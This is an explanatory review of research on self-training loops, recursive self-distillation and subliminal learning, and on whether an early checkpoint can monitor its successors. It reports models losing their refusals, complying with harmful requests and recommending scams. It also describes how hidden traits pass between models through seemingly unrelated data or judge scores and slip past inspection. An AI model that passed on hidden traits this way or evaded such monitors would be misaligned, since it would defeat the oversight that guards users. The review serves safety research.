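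*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested models before and after several kinds of self-training. In one of them, Absolute Zero, a single model invents coding tasks and learns by trying to solve them. Every model that trained on its own generated data, from Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion weights to a Llama model with 70 billion, became less safe on the benchmarks. In two runs of 200 steps, tested every ten steps, safety declined gradually. A separate agent that had learned to operate a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and no longer avoided phishing websites.

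*Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) reports similar drops in refusal rates for Qwen, Gemma and Llama models. The models refused 96–99% of harmful requests at the start and about 70–75% after 500 steps, with most of the drop in the first 200. The pattern was the same for Absolute Zero and a second self-training algorithm.

*SEABench* (2026) argues that earlier before-and-after comparisons don't distinguish failures caused by self-training from those due to chance or something else. Chance is unlikely to explain a 25-point fall in three model families, but the comparison doesn't show which part of the training is responsible.

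Including an old checkpoint among the labellers would probably not have prevented the decline. In Absolute Zero, it would have graded solutions to coding tasks, and a correct program doesn't reveal whether the model that wrote it has become more willing to explain a scam. For M_0 to penalize harmful answers, a designer would have to add dangerous requests to the loop's prompts, so that M_0 could compare harmful answers with refusals. Nobody appears to have tried this with a checkpoint ensemble.

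### When each version teaches the next

*Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) studies a loop in which the current model is always its own teacher. The teacher is given a prompt followed by a short cue, such as the word "Excellent". The student is trained to give the same token probabilities without the cue, then becomes the next teacher. Training used only 20 harmful prompts, all of which the starting models refused or answered safely. The cue alone didn't make those models any more compliant.

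The table shows how often the models complied with 440 other harmful requests.

| Training with the cue "Excellent" | Phi-4 14B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 26% | 31% |
| Harmful prompts, teacher writes the answers | 94% | 97% |
| Selected harmless prompts, teacher writes the answers | 70% | 83% |
| Selected harmless prompts, student writes the answers | 70% | 53% |

Performance on mathematics and instruction following did not decline, so ordinary capability tests would not have detected the change. Qwen's compliance still rose to as much as 64% when the cue was replaced with feedback from a simulated user who praised the model's refusals.

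In other cases behaviour held steady. The cue "Do not help with my request" left compliance about the same or lowered it. In early trials, randomly generated harmless prompts didn't cause misalignment. Harmless prompts caused it only after a search for ones whose updates pushed the model towards the answers of an already misaligned model. The published figures also come from the point in training with the highest misalignment scores on a separate set of questions, so they show how bad the loop can get, and a typical run may be much milder.

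An early checkpoint looks most promising against this failure. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tentatively suggest that the cue slightly shifts the first few tokens of an answer and that each new teacher amplifies the shift. A frozen M_0 would produce the same small shift every time. M_0 still refused when it saw the cue, so a student that copied it exactly would refuse too. This is an inference, because the teacher changed with every update in the published runs.

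### Subliminal learning

A trait can also pass from one model to another through data that appear unrelated to it, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. A teacher model, instructed to love cats, continues lists of three-digit numbers. A program discards any output that contains anything except numbers and separators. A copy of the original model, without the instruction, then trains on the remaining lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the copy now tends to answer "cat".

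Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only four animals in the open-weight Qwen2.5-7B. Nief and colleagues obtained it for more animals by changing the LoRA settings. Qwen's rate of naming wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, but was only 12.9% when they removed the system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) used in training. The effect vanished when they trained all the model's weights instead of a LoRA.

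A teacher model can also pass on harmful traits. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a teacher with an "evil" system prompt wrote training data consisting only of numbers. On 300 test prompts, students gave unsafe answers 10.7% of the time after training on 10,000 examples and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a control. When asked how to make a quick buck, the student trained on the most data recommended online scams. A safety test of a student trained on a small pilot dataset could therefore miss most of the effect.

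### Why a common starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about a student that starts from the same weights as its teacher. In outline, let training move the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. The teacher's outputs on some unrelated data then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how each output responds to each weight. One small step to reduce the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. To see whether this follows the teacher's own change, take the inner product of the two:

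Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student moves partly in the direction of the teacher's change, Δ, whenever the outputs differ, and it never moves against it. If Δ came from one training step towards a trait, the student's step also favours that trait, to a first approximation.

A toy model with two weights shows why the starting point matters. Both weights start at zero, the second controls how much the model likes cats, and the number the model writes is their sum. Training moves the teacher's weights to 1 and 2, so its output is 3. A student that starts with the same weights raises both to match that output, and so comes to like cats more. In a model with different starting weights, the output might be the first weight minus the second. That student would lower the second weight to approach 3, and would like cats less.

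The theorem covers a single step, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the start. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tested longer training on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had ten outputs for the digits and three with no meaning. Students trained only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise still classified 55.3% of real digits correctly. Removing the part of each update that pointed towards better digit recognition reduced accuracy to 10.1%, about chance. A penalty for moving away from the starting model, relaxed later in training, reduced accuracy only to 49.0%.

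The original experiments found no transfer between models that started from different random weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found some transfer between such models, using small Pythia models and number sequences. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students preferred the target animal more than every control did, and the median increase over matched controls was 35.3 percentage points. When the two models differed in starting weights and in the order of their training data, those figures fell to 19% and 0.8 points. Transfer therefore does not require a common origin, but a common origin made it much stronger in this setting. When students learned from the teacher's token probabilities instead, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. Tang and colleagues also found transfer after training all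 the weights, contrary to Nief and colleagues' result.

All models in a checkpoint ensemble share a common origin. If a loop restarts from M_0 each round and trains it on outputs from the latest version, M_t, a harmful trait in M_t could pass to the fresh copy through those outputs, even if the old checkpoints inspect every one and correctly find nothing wrong. If the loop instead continues from M_t, the next version already has the trait, and labels on harmless text provide little training signal to remove it.

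### When the labeller writes nothing

In those experiments the teacher supplied text or probabilities for the student to copy. Hidden preferences can also pass through scores, even when the labeller does nothing but score the student's outputs.

In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral Qwen2.5-7B student write five number sequences per prompt. A second copy of the model, acting as judge, scored each sequence by how much an instruction to love a certain animal raised the sequence's log-probability. The highest- and lowest-scoring sequences formed a preference pair. After DPO, the student favoured the judge's animal more than a control model did on 80% of questions for cats and 96% for lions, but only 44% for pandas. With the labels reversed, the figures fell to 2%, 4% and 28%.

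A second round strengthened the effect when the student imitated the preferred sequences, but weakened it when the student was trained with DPO. When a judge with the same instruction chose between sequences in writing, the preference didn't transfer in the intended direction. Written grades may therefore transfer a judge's preferences less than scores based on probabilities, such as those in *CREAM*.

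That scoring rule subtracts a neutral judge's score to isolate the bias. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, used the judge's full score, as a real loop would. Their student models, with 1 to 2 billion weights, wrote invented words or numbers and were trained with GRPO. The judge was the student's own base model with an added preference for one animal, much like an M_0 with a hidden fault. Each run was paired with another whose judge preferred a different animal. The preference passed to the student in 17 of 46 valid combinations of model, animals and type of text. Judges from another model family, or with 8 billion weights, produced no detectable transfer in any single combination.

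The same design transferred a preference for rude or harsh answers to some Qwen students' descriptions of themselves. But these effects shifted the students' implied choices by at most about one percentage point, and some preferences moved the student in the opposite direction. The experiment shows that preferences can pass to a student this way, but it doesn't show that this would make a deployed model dangerous.

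Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, found much larger effects with a richer signal. They fine-tuned a teacher on harmful advice, then had it score each token of an aligned student's answers to harmless prompts. For Llama 3.1 8B, the student's share of misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 67.2%, compared with the teacher's 83.3%. When the prompts were mathematics problems, the student's share reached only 24.5%. In a similar test on Qwen3-14B, deleting the student's visibly misaligned outputs before each update made no difference.

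The same study contains the best evidence in favour of early checkpoints. Askin and colleagues made students misaligned, then trained them with an aligned teacher. The students' behaviour returned almost to the original model's level, including when the teacher only scored tokens the students wrote. A sound M_0 might therefore restore good behaviour even through ordinary prompts. But the teacher scored every token, which gives far more information than a grade or a vote, and nothing was still pushing the students towards misalignment. Askin and colleagues suggest that the models' earlier safety training may also have made good behaviour easier to restore than to remove.

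Testing M_0 beforehand doesn't fully predict what a student will learn from its labels. Tang and colleagues used synthetic documents to give teacher models a preference for bears. The teachers were about equally biased whether the documents stated the preference at the start or the end, but they passed on much less of the bias when it was stated at the start. Kim and Choi propose a more direct check, which measures before training whether a judge's scores on the student's outputs reflect a named trait and whether they would push the student towards it. In their tests of rude, harsh and persuasive judges, the check identified the combinations with no transfer, but it can't detect a trait that nobody thought to name.

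### Could an early version follow its successor's work?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a weaker early version can recognise harm in a stronger successor's work. The answer probably depends on the harm. Telling a refusal from instructions for making a weapon takes little expertise, so M_0 could probably penalise the changes that Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured, if the prompts brought them out. A flaw planted in a long program is harder to see. In tests by Shao and colleagues, agents built on leading models of 2025 failed to reject malicious tools from the internet nearly 93% of the time. Those tools were written to look appealing. An M_0 that can't follow its successor's code would be at a further disadvantage.

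The meanings of a model's words may also shift if it trains over many rounds on data that it has selected. M_0 would then read a successor's explanation in the old sense and approve reasoning that no longer describes what the successor does. Pope, Owen Dudney and Roman Engeler raise this as a risk to investigate, not as a measured effect, in a research agenda on supervising AIs that improve AIs.

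### The early version as a point of comparison

An engineer can use M_0 without asking it to judge anything, by giving M_0 and M_t the same prompts and measuring how their behaviour differs. A fall in refusals from 98% to 73% on 440 requests, for example, would be clear from the recorded answers alone, because chance variation in such a test is about two percentage points.

Comparing token probabilities can reveal where an answer changed. Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the starting and current models at each token, and found it concentrated at the beginning of answers. Averaging over whole answers could hide such a change. If M_0 opens with a refusal 95% of the time and M_t 60% of the time, the divergence at that position is 0.33, but the average over a 100-token answer that is otherwise unchanged is only 0.003.

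Both methods require someone to choose the right prompts. Pope's agenda proposes a way to find changes that nobody was looking for. A program samples many texts from the earlier and later models and groups them by concept, and another model labels each group. If one group is "positive statements about geese" and 90% of its texts come from the later model, training has probably made the model more positive about geese. The method doesn't require M_0 to understand its successor. The agenda presents it as a direction for research and reports no results.

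The comparison has to include everything that changed. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B write down lessons from its past work and consult them later. Its refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Its weights stayed the same, so comparing saved weights would have shown no difference. The reference has to be the original agent, without the accumulated notes.

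A successful loop also produces many differences between versions, most of them improvements, so someone has to pick out the harmful ones. Pope suggests asking a language model whether each change fits what the training was meant to achieve. This again requires trusting a judge, but the judge can come from outside the loop, and people can check a short list of labelled changes far more easily than thousands of outputs.
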